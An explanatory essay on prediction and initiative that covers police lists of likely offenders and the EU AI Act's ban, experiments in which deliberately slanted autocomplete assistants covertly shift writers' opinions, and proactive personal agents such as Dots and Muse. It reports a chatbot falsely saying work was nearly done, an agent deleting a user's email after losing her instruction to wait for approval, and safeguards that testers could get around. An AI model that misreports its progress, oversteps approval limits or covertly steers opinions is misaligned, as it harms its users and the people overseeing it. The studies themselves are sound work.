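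In both programmes, police attention could raise the scores of the people it targeted. Version 5 of the Chicago score counted arrests for violence, so if officers searched the list for suspects, the resulting arrests could raise the same people's scores. In Pasco, an unpaid fine for a property offence could lead to a warrant and an arrest, and an arrest added points. Deputies also told the analysts who chose the next targets what they had learned on their visits. Excluding arrests for minor offences from the score or counting only convictions would weaken this feedback, though extra police attention can also lead to convictions.

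### Whether a list denies that people can change

Some critics would object to these lists even if the predictions were accurate, because people can decide not to do what their record suggests, and the police who list them treat them as if they had already decided to do it. Pasco's manual is open to this objection because it describes prolific offenders as people who have "taken to a career of crime" and are "not likely to reform". Taylor had 14 arrests before she turned 17 and went to prison. Nine months after her release, she had no new arrests, but deputies knocked on her door at 7:32 on New Year's morning and said they would keep monitoring her for a couple of years. Saunders and colleagues cite evidence that people's tendency to commit crimes drops sharply with age whatever risk factors they had earlier, which suggests that Taylor was not unusual.

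A defender of the lists can reply that assigning someone a probability doesn't deny their ability to choose. A listed person in Chicago had a 0.7% chance of dying in a homicide that year, and if the chance of committing one were similar, that person would almost certainly not kill anyone. Doctors offer treatment to people at high risk of a heart attack without suggesting that they are certain to have one. Parole boards consider the risk of another offence before they release a prisoner. If a city has only enough youth workers for a few hundred people, it has to choose whom to help, and ignoring risk would waste the help. The legal scholar Michael Tonry, whom Saunders and colleagues cite, considers prediction less troubling in policing than elsewhere in criminal justice, because a judge will review the case before anyone is punished.

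The reply succeeds against the claim that prediction is disrespectful in itself. It is a much weaker defense of what happened in Pasco, where the burden came from visits and fines that no judge had approved in advance. Parole is also a weak comparison because it follows a conviction and a hearing. Its predictions are not always good, either. The Dutch justice ministry told its probation service to correct or stop using an algorithm called OxRec after an investigation found that its estimates of reoffending risk were wrong in a quarter of cases.

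The comparison with medicine holds only if the police are making an offer. One test is whether refusing leaves a person worse off than if the police had never listed them. A patient who declines a pill loses only its benefit. A Pasco family who declined to talk could be fined, and someone in Chicago who ignored a visit could face harsher charges later, so those visits carried a threat even when the officers were kind. Under Pettit's account of domination, the officers' power to return whenever they chose would restrict a family's freedom even when they stayed away. False positives also matter less when the offer is real, because offering someone job training they don't need harms almost nobody.

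Threats can still be justified. Saunders and colleagues cite a review of programmes that warn small groups of active offenders to expect a swift response to further violence. The review found promising reductions in crime, but the police and community groups in those programmes had identified people by what they were known to be doing. Officers have much less justification for threatening someone because of whom that person was once arrested with.

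Respecting people's capacity to change also means that a change in behaviour should alter their score. Chicago's frozen scores did not meet this requirement. The department kept scores for people it had not arrested for over four years, although under its own rules they should no longer have had one. People also need to know that they are on a list before they can dispute it, so an early prediction is of little use to them if they first learn of it when police come to the door. The Institute for Justice says that Pasco notified nobody and offered no way to appeal. In court, the sheriff cited occasions when the office had told the plaintiffs about the consequences of being a prolific offender, but the plaintiffs said that these were only informal warnings.

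### What European law forbids

The European Union has banned one kind of crime prediction outright. Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a law firm's summary, quotes the wording of Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act. The ban applies when three conditions are all met:

1. Someone sells an AI system, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The system assesses or predicts the risk that a particular person will commit a criminal offence.
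3. It does so "based solely on" profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics.

Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Recital 42 of the EU AI Act, which explains the ban's purpose, lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics. It bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which people should be judged on what they have actually done.

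Most of the argument will be about the word "solely". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's guidelines say that other information takes a system outside the ban only if that information is real, substantial and meaningful. The Act also expressly permits AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a criminal activity, if the assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to that activity. Such a system counts as high-risk and must meet requirements that include human oversight. The ban does not cover predictions about places rather than people, predictions of administrative offences, or systems used exclusively for national security. It can cover a private company acting for the police.

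It is unclear whether the Act would have banned either American programme. Chicago's first model predicted who would be killed, and the ban covers only predictions of offending. Pasco's analysts chose the final names, so the sheriff could have argued that a human made the assessment. But a five-year-old arrest relates to an earlier crime rather than one the person is now involved in, and an analyst who merely approves a computer's selection adds nothing of substance. Pasco's simple points formula, which the plaintiffs' lawyer called "a glorified Excel spreadsheet", might not count as AI, though the visits would be just as hard on families.

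The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August of that year. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no regulator had announced any action under any of the Act's prohibitions. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The meaning of "solely" will therefore remain uncertain until courts rule on it.

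The Act does not bind public authorities in Britain, where the Ministry of Justice has studied whether data held by the police and government can improve predictions of who will commit homicide. The campaign group Statewatch revealed the work in April 2025. The ministry said the project was for research only and used data on people with at least one conviction, while Statewatch said it also used data on people with none. As long as nobody acts on the predictions, researchers can check them against what people go on to do. If probation officers or police began to intervene, researchers would need a comparison group to test the predictions.

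## Text suggestions that arrive before the writer has chosen the words

Email programs, phones and word processors predict the next few words a person will write, acting only seconds ahead, whereas police who list likely offenders act months or years before any offence. The prediction usually appears as grey text after the cursor, and the writer can press a key to accept it or keep typing to dismiss it. The suggestion is only advice, because nothing enters the text if the writer does nothing. Writers therefore have far more opportunity to refuse than people whose fingers are moved by a muscle stimulator, but suggestions still influence what they write.

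### How a suggestion is made and when it appears

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. A phone keyboard may simply show the three likeliest words. To suggest a whole phrase, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid \text{text}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid \text{text}, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

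Long suggestions rarely match what the writer would have written, because each added word is another chance to differ. If each word had an 80% chance of being the writer's own next word, a ten-word suggestion would have about an 11% chance (0.8<sup>10</sup>) of matching completely. A writer who accepts a long suggestion is therefore usually accepting different words from the ones they would have written, though the difference may be small.

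Most writing assistants wait for the writer to pause before suggesting text. People often pause to think, so the suggestion tends to appear while they are looking for words. A writer who already has a sentence in mind can compare the suggestion with it, but one who doesn't ends up deciding whether they agree with the suggestion instead of searching for a sentence of their own.

Suppose Maya is writing about social media, pauses after "I think", and sees the suggestion "it helps people stay in touch with distant relatives". If she accepts it, the suggestion has changed her text, and if she then views social media more favorably, it may have changed her opinion too. If she rejects it and writes that messages are no substitute for visiting relatives, the text and the opinion are hers, but the suggestion led her to write about relatives.

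### Effects on the text

*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) reports an early experiment with a small model that suggested single words. In the experiment, 109 people each wrote 12 photo captions on a touchscreen keyboard. The keyboard showed three suggestions all the time, only when the model was confident, or never. To compare the captions fairly, the researchers counted a word as predictable if the model would have offered it before the writer typed its first letter, even when suggestions were switched off.

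| Suggestions shown | Words per caption | Predictable words | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.6 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Only when confident | 13.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Always | 13.9 | 8.3 | 5.6 |

With suggestions, people used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption. Saving effort can't fully explain this, because people wrote the longest captions when they had to type every letter. Arnold and colleagues propose that suggestions sometimes lead people to skip a word. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" sees "tennis" suggested and leaves out "green". The effect is small and the model was much weaker than current ones, but longer suggestions seem to have a larger effect. In a doctoral dissertation, Arnold (2020) found that suggested phrases made writing more predictable than suggested words did, and that phrases with a positive slant made it more positive.

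*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a later experiment on whether suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o pull writers from different cultures towards one style. In it, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and asked a boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggestions of up to ten words. On a scale where 1 means the same, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Indian writers moved towards the Americans' unaided style more than Americans moved towards the Indians'.

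The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Most Indian writers ignored these, but the suggestions also affected how they described Indian subjects. Essays on Diwali written without suggestions mentioned worship of the goddess Laxmi, whereas those written with suggestions focused on sweets, gifts and family gatherings. A program that guessed each writer's country from their leave requests, which named no dishes or festivals, was right 82.9% of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 60% when they wrote with them.

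Some of the statistics make the evidence look stronger than it is. The main test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, although they come from only 118 people. The agreement between several different analyses is more persuasive. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, since suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

Help that comes after a draft can change the text too. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found that language models polishing people's writing kept the core content but reduced the variation in its complexity by 21–50%. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models altered the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Oxford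 Internet Institute) reports that models editing posts on contested topics shifted the posts' stance despite instructions to preserve it. People who write first may still end up with a text that doesn't say what they meant, but they have an original to check it against.

### Effects on opinion

Arnold and colleagues studied photo captions, which could not show whether suggestions change what people believe. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* by having 1,506 Americans write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without an assistant. The others had one based on GPT-3, a model now several generations old, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Its suggestions appeared about 1.5 seconds after the writer paused.

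Independent judges then rated every sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The effect was largest among people who finished quickly, so some writers were probably just saving time, but it was still significant among those who took four to six minutes.

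The effect on the opinions people later reported was smaller. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The researchers had not asked for opinions beforehand, to avoid committing people to a position, so they could compare groups but not measure how individuals' opinions changed.

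Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues filled this gap with a follow-up published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in all. The first used GPT-3.5 and was about standardised tests in schools. People who wrote with an assistant that favoured the tests ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing and shifted less, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole shift.

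In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting by people with felony convictions, genetically modified crops or fracking. Those with a biased assistant, now based on GPT-4, moved towards its position, while those without one did not. Folhapress' *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026) reports that the assistant opposed both the death penalty and letting people with felony convictions vote, so the effect was not limited to one side of politics.

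Opinions shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions, about 30% of those who had the assistant in the first experiment. Because these people chose to refuse, they may have differed from the other participants from the start. But Jakesch and colleagues found that writers who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so this group probably included many people who opposed its view. That would tend to hide a shift toward the assistant's view.

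The results show what a deliberately one-sided assistant can do in a single session. An ordinary email program would probably be less consistently biased, but people would use it far more often. The researchers have not measured how long the change lasts, and they don't know its cause. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards.

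### Why warnings did not help

Few participants noticed the bias. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of participants who had an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. The researchers expected that telling people about the bias would protect them, so in the second experiment they warned some participants beforehand and informed others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

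An experiment on sycophantic chatbots had a similar result. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real personal conflicts with a chatbot that tended to take their side. A label warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less. But the label did not reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

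Warning writers to distrust a suggestion doesn't supply the thought they might have had without it. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings may have to appear alongside the biased suggestions. Delaying the suggestions until writers have something to compare them with might work better.

### Who began the thought

In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated assistant, then interviewed each person over a replay of the session. Many began with their own memories, such as friends they had made during the pandemic, but were interrupted by a suggestion. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said. "I'm reading the sentence." This person, a trained writer, started typing faster so the assistant would have no pause in which to offer ideas.

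After a suggestion appeared, the writers mostly asked themselves whether they agreed with it. If they did, they often accepted it and added an example from their own lives. Some who disagreed wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined their topic even though they rejected it. The writers still felt in control because they could change anything.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that people wrote more about topics the assistant had raised. This correlation alone could be misleading, because a model also bases its suggestions on what the writer has already written. However, assistants were assigned at random, and people given the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did. The assistant must therefore have introduced some of those topics.

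Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested timing more directly in *Timing Matters*. They asked 60 people to come up with arguments for a health claim, for example that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of some illnesses. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write three ideas of their own first. The model gave ideas only on request, unlike an assistant that interrupts. Everyone then rated the experience out of 7.

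| Average rating | Model from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of autonomy | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Sense of ownership | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Credit to oneself | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Credit to the model | 5.4 | 4.2 |

Those who started with the model also produced ideas closer to the model's, partly because the design required the others to come up with three ideas before seeing any of the model's. The people who thought first may also have been right to claim more credit. The experiment shows that people notice the loss of initiative when they have to ask a model for ideas, whereas many of the writers Bhat and colleagues studied did not notice it when suggestions appeared unasked. People who thought first also listed more ideas, 5.6 against 3.9 on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.063).

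### Speed, access and the freedom to ignore

The most obvious benefit of suggestions is speed, but the time saved varies a great deal. In the sessions that Bhat and colleagues analysed, people took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Reading the suggestions seems to have taken up much of the time they saved on typing. Agarwal and colleagues found much larger savings, of 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. The suggestions in their study were shorter and appeared about 0.6 seconds into a pause, which may have made them quicker to use.

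Slow typists gained the most speed from suggestions in the caption experiment, while some of the fastest typists slowed down. People made fewer typing errors with suggestions and strongly preferred having them. Arnold and colleagues note that engineers first developed predictive text for poor typists and people with motor impairments. For someone who finds each keystroke tiring or painful, slightly shorter and more predictable captions may be a minor drawback compared with the effort saved, though none of these experiments tested such writers separately.

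People writing in a second language may also gain more from suggestions. The Indian participants, most of whom were probably not native English speakers, took 53% of their text from the model, and the Americans took 42%. But the Indian participants had to modify suggestions more often and gained less speed from each one they accepted. A model that suggested Indian foods and festivals to Indian writers might give them the same help with less pressure to write like Americans.

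Writers also ignore most suggestions. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study accepted only 12.3% of the suggestions they saw and dismissed most of the rest within half a second, probably without reading them properly. In the 2023 experiment, about a quarter of people with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions. This is good evidence that people don't accept whatever appears, but weaker evidence that they are unaffected, because a writer may read a suggestion, refuse it and still take up its topic.

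### Replies drafted for a man who cannot speak

Scientific American reports that a volunteer who cannot speak can now produce synthetic speech at about the speed of ordinary conversation, using a brain implant made by Neuralink and the chatbot Grok, which suggests and drafts his replies. Someone with a keyboard would lose only a few seconds by turning suggestions off, but this man would answer slowly, perhaps after the conversation had moved on, or not at all. Because the drafts let him take part in conversations, they may give him more influence over what happens than composing every word himself would.

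A chatbot can offer a draft before a writer has decided what to say. Suppose a friend asks whether he wants visitors on Sunday and the chatbot offers four replies. However long and fluent they are, his choice among them conveys no more information than two yes-or-no answers would. If all four are cheerful and he is feeling low, he can reject them, but the friend may take his silence as an answer, and choosing the least bad reply is quicker.

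The ethicist Nita Farahany expects a chatbot that mediates everything a person says to have an outsized influence on them, because what people express becomes part of their sense of who they are. The experiments on opinion make this plausible, although they did not involve implant users. Farahany and colleagues propose that developers have a legal duty to act in users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers do. The chatbot could also let an implant user give a word or two first, such as "no, tired", and draft replies from that. This would be a little slower, but the user would begin the reply.

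### Whether accepting a sentence makes it one's own

People have long adopted words they did not write. Someone who signs a birthday card with a printed verse means what the verse says. A writer who accepts a suggested sentence can make it their own in the same way, and is usually responsible for it too. A person who posts a false accusation suggested by a model can't excuse themselves by saying they only pressed a key, since they could easily have left it out.

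This account works best when people read what they accept. Two of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed said that after a few good suggestions, they began accepting others without reading them to the end. The writers are responsible for publishing those sentences, but they hadn't yet adopted the views in them as their own.

A harder case is a writer who reads every suggested sentence and agrees with it. Another interviewed writer had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one criticism after another because "they weren't wrong". Suppose someone believes five good things and five bad things about social media, and an assistant suggests only the bad ones. The writer could honestly accept all five suggestions and produce an essay whose overall verdict they don't share. Being able to refuse any sentence gives a writer much less control over what the essay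 leaves out than over what it includes.

A thought that began with a machine can still become the writer's own. People also get ideas from friends and newspapers, and a suggestion can improve someone's reasoning by raising a point they had missed. But a newspaper reader usually knows the paper's slant and can finish the article before starting to write. Most people in the experiments did not notice the assistant's slant, and its suggestions affected them more than a list of the same arguments did.

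One test of autonomy is whether people would still stand by an opinion after learning how they came to hold it. The opinions of participants who learned of the bias afterwards did not shift back. These participants may have considered the arguments and found them good, or they may have been unable to undo the influence. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Naaman himself writes down his thoughts before turning to AI for help, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine", he told Science News. Thinking first took longer in the experiment on timing, with an average of 711 seconds spent on the task, compared with 575 for people who had the model from the start.

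## Personal AI agents that start tasks unasked

A personal AI agent can begin a task that a person has forgotten or not yet thought of, whereas a text suggestion continues what the person has begun to write. OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September 2026, and Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* relays an example from the company. A tester had written an article and forgotten to bill the publication. The agent detected this, prepared an invoice and sent it once the tester approved. The tester might have remembered a week later or not at all, so the agent had to predict what the tester would want done as well as what they would do.

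### What the agents may do alone

OpenAI first offered Dots, its personal agents, to people on its more expensive plans. On 2 December 2026 it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. Meta released a rival agent, Muse, on 8 September. The market intelligence firm Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports. The article also lists competitors from xAI, Microsoft and a startup called Instinct.

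When an OpenAI dot has no assignment, it does what the company calls proactive research. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes the company's rules for this mode. The dot may read sources its user has connected and save private notes, but its research tools cannot message other people, change content in apps or control a browser. Users cannot relax these limits. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), some dots can also text their user unprompted, but they cannot text anyone else.

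When a dot acts on what it has found, it follows a separate set of built-in rules for when to go ahead and when to ask, and users can add their own. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) explains that these Custom Rules sort actions into those the dot may perform alone, those that need approval and those it may not perform at all. Buying something always involves the user. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes Wallet, a feature in which the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that OpenAI has extended Wallet to US subscribers on its $20 plan.

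Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes Muse as an agent built to suggest ideas and help people meet their goals. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), Muse can review messages in a connected email account and point out anything important without being asked. Before it sends an email or buys something, it shows the user what it is about to do and waits for approval. Users must approve every purchase, but they can let Muse do other tasks without asking and choose how long this permission lasts.

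| | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Before any request | Reads connected sources, saves notes, may text its user | Reviews connected email, suggests ideas |
| Purchases | User approves each one | User approves each one |
| Other actions | Built-in rules, which the user can tighten or loosen | Asks before important ones, unless the user has waived this |
| What it remembers | User cannot delete single memories | User can view and edit memories |

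Without instructions, these agents therefore mostly read and prepare. That is more cautious than the advertising suggests, but it depends on settings. Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* found that Muse's default setting asks for permission for only some actions, and xAI's *Use Grok Bot* states that most of its agent's actions run without approval. The row on memory also matters because if a dot has wrongly noted that its user wants to hear about every cheap flight to Lisbon, the user can tell it to stop but cannot find and delete that note.

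### When acting beats waiting

The standard rule for when a machine should act without a request dates from the 1990s. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described LookOut, a program that read a person's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. If the probability was high enough, it opened the calendar and filled in the appointment. Harari and Amir, in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), summarise Horvitz's principle as saying that a system should base its actions on its confidence, the user's goals and the consequences of errors. They add that in 2019 Amershi and colleagues turned such ideas into widely used design guidelines, which include choosing the right moment to act and making clear why the system acted.

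In its simplest form, the rule compares two amounts. Let *B* be what the user gains if the machine acts and is right, *C* what the user loses if it acts and is wrong, and *p* the probability that it is right. Acting is worthwhile on average when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

The learning thermostat made the same calculation with the price of gas and the discomfort of a cold house. Suppose a user's dentist's appointment clashes with a meeting at work, and an agent moves the appointment unasked. If the user wanted this, the agent saves them a five-minute phone call. If the user meant to skip the meeting, they spend 45 minutes getting the appointment back. Moving the appointment therefore saves time on average only if the probability that the user wants it moved is above 45/(5 + 45), or 0.9. At exactly 0.9, nine good decisions save 45 minutes in total and one bad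 decision wastes 45 minutes.

Horvitz also allowed the machine to ask the user whether to act. The table shows how many minutes the user gains on average, assuming that reading and answering a question takes half a minute and that the user spots every mistake.

| Probability that the agent is right | Do nothing | Act at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −42.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −20 | 2 |
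| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.45 |

Asking is the best option when the probability is between 0.1 and about 0.989. Below that range it is better to do nothing, and above it, to act at once. The threshold of 0.9 for acting is therefore too low for an agent that can easily reach its user, but it is right when the user can't be reached in time, for example because they are on a plane and the dentist needs an answer within the hour.

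The table applies only if people read what they approve. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worried that people would approve requests by reflex if Muse asked about every small action. In the example, if the agent is right 95% of the time, 100 requests contain about five mistakes and take the user 50 minutes to read. Each mistake the user catches saves 45 minutes, so the user has to catch at least two of the five to save time overall. Someone who approves requests without reading them would do better to let the agent act without asking, and would then know that nobody was checking its actions.

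### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only results, but people sometimes care about having made a decision themselves. Call the value of this *V*, and suppose the user loses it whenever the agent acts first. The threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{C+V}{B+C}$$

If deciding is worth two minutes to the user, the threshold in the example rises from 0.9 to 0.94. If it is worth five minutes, as much as the agent saves, the threshold is 1, and even an agent that is never wrong should wait. Many people would feel this way about choosing a birthday present for their daughter, even if the agent would have picked the same one, though few do about booking a dentist's appointment. For chores that people dread, such as chasing a refund, *V* may be negative.

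An agent can learn *B* and *C* from experience much more easily than *V*. A purchase record shows that a father approved the present, and perhaps that he did not return it, but not whether he would rather have thought of it himself.

The rule also applies to one action at a time, so it misses losses that appear only when tasks add up. Suppose an agent starts 20 small tasks a day and gets 95% of them right. By the rule, each task is worthwhile, and together they save 50 minutes a day even after accounting for the one that goes wrong. But someone who lets the agent answer all their friends' messages for a year may no longer know how their friends are, even though the loss from each message was too small to change the rule's result.

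*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines low-priority requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Each refusal might be sensible given how busy she is, but if most of them went to the same shy student, she would have neglected that student without deciding to.

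A defender of the agents could say that small savings also add up, and that 50 minutes a day is enough to see the friends in person. Some people do spend the time that way. A maker could respect both points by applying the rule to a month of tasks as well as to each one, and by occasionally asking users whether they want to take back any kinds of task.

### Help that threatens and help that empowers

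Harari and Amir tested how people react to help they have not requested. They asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT for help. Others read that a message from ChatGPT had popped up while they worked, offering to come up with ideas if they uploaded the data. Two more groups read the same stories with a colleague in place of ChatGPT. The researchers then measured self-threat, or how far an event challenges a person's sense of being competent and independent.

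Unrequested help caused more self-threat than requested help. This threat made people less willing to accept the help, less likely to expect to use it in future and less confident that the technology would improve their work. A second experiment with 571 people compared an AI that offers help with one that provides it automatically. Both were more threatening than requested help, and the difference between them was not statistically significant, although Harari and Amir had thought an offer might feel milder because the person can refuse it.

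That second result is a problem for makers who rely on approval. Asking first protects users from a wrong action, but they may take the question to mean that they were not managing alone. However, the participants only imagined the situation, and Harari and Amir deliberately chose a task that reflects on a person's competence. The experiments are therefore better evidence about an agent that rewrites someone's presentation overnight than about one that finds cheaper car insurance, a task few people take pride in.

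A study of real use seems to suggest the opposite. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025. Participants kept diaries, and the researchers interviewed them and watched them at home and at work. Participants most often reported that AI had made them more able to shape their lives. A flight attendant credited it with helping her become a DJ, and the father of an autistic boy could now judge whether clinicians were worth their fees.

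These gains outweighed even serious failures. One business owner, whom the study calls Rhonda, asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she said had also helped her leave a religious cult. People whose lives were unstable reported the largest gains. Many participants also worried, including one who caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum.

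The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Beacock and colleagues studied chatbots, which people choose to consult, and used "agency" to mean a lasting sense of what one can do in the world. Harari and Amir measured how people reacted to a single moment when someone else took the initiative. A person can feel more capable after a year of asking for help and still resent help they didn't ask for.

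Harari and Amir, however, found that people felt more threatened by help from an AI than from a colleague, even when they had requested it. The choice of participants may explain the difference. Beacock and colleagues recruited people who already used AI every day, and anyone it had made feel incompetent would probably have stopped using it. Four of the nine researchers also worked for Google, which sells such systems, although they warn in the paper that feeling more capable may not lead to lasting ability or power. Neither study involved an agent like Dots or Muse. To find out how those agents affect people, researchers would have to give the same agent to two similar groups of users and let it start tasks unasked in only one group.

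### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent may also do something its user has forbidden. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had begun deleting her email. She had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. By her account, the agent had to condense its record of the conversation to make room, and her instruction to wait was lost. She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

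Yue had started the task and was watching, but a user whose agent starts work overnight would not find out until morning. The case also shows that a limit stated only in a conversation is weak, because the agent can lose the instruction while still being able to delete.

ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*, which relays a Reuters report, says Meta employees testing Muse before its release found security flaws, unreliable behaviour and safeguards that the agent or its users could get around. Meta delayed the launch and later decided that Muse had reached the minimum level of safety. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* quotes the company's warning that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", though Meta expects its safety systems to make them rarer and less harmful.

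Newer models seem to overstep less. In a test by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra confirmation and automated review reduced them further. But users can't tell from a relative figure how often to expect trouble. If the older model went wrong in 10 tasks out of 100, the newer one would go wrong in about one, and an agent that works around the clock can complete 100 tasks quickly.

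Vague instructions make it hard to define what counts as overstepping. OpenAI advised users of an earlier agent to avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything", but at the launch of Dots it presented them as "built to handle everything", according to The Indian Express. An agent given such a broad task has to decide for itself what it is authorized to do, and a user who never stated any limits will find it hard to show that the agent overstepped.

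### Previews, undoing and spending limits

A preview shows the user an action before it happens. It works best when the action is short and its consequences are visible, as when OpenAI's Wallet displays the merchant, items and total. It works less well for a long email, where a single sentence may cause the damage. Makers can protect people's attention by showing previews only for actions that need review. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* singles out actions that affect another service, expose sensitive information or are difficult to undo.

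When Grok Bot, xAI's agent, sends a request to a user who is in the conversation, it waits indefinitely for an answer. If the work began without the user, the request expires after about ten minutes. Silence then presumably counts as a refusal, which is the right choice for an action nobody requested, since the user may not know that the agent has asked.

An undo period reduces *C*, the harm from a wrong action. If the user in the dentist example could restore the old appointment in five minutes, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 5/(5 + 5), or 0.5. An undo period therefore justifies giving an agent more independence than almost any plausible improvement in its predictions would. But it works much better for calendars and files than for messages, because a message can't be taken back once someone has read it. A delay before sending would help if the user is awake to cancel the message.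 xAI points out that approving or refusing a proposed action does not reverse work the agent has already completed. For purchases, users of OpenAI's Wallet keep their card's usual protections in disputes that qualify, though a dispute is slower and less certain than an undo button.

Spending limits reduce the worst possible loss but do not make mistakes rarer. A monthly limit protects the user better than a limit on each purchase, because an agent that may spend up to €40 per purchase can still spend €390 on ten purchases of €39. Spending limits also do not stop an agent from sending a hundred embarrassing emails, but a daily limit on messages would restrict how many it could send.

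### Boundaries set in advance

Baum and colleagues argue that supervising an agent step by step defeats the purpose of having one, while looking over its work from time to time catches some harms too late. They propose that the user also exercise control beforehand, by writing what they call a normative agenda. This is a structured set of rules, constraints and values, together with conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Control then has three phases:

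1. Specify: the user sets the task and the agenda.
2. Act: the agent plans and works within the agenda, and hands over to the user when one of the conditions arises.
3. Inspect: the user reviews the record and the agent's stated reasons, and revises the agenda for next time.

Baum and colleagues draw on Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten levels of automation, who divides a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, because attention drifts. They therefore move much of the supervisor's effort to planning before the work and learning after it.

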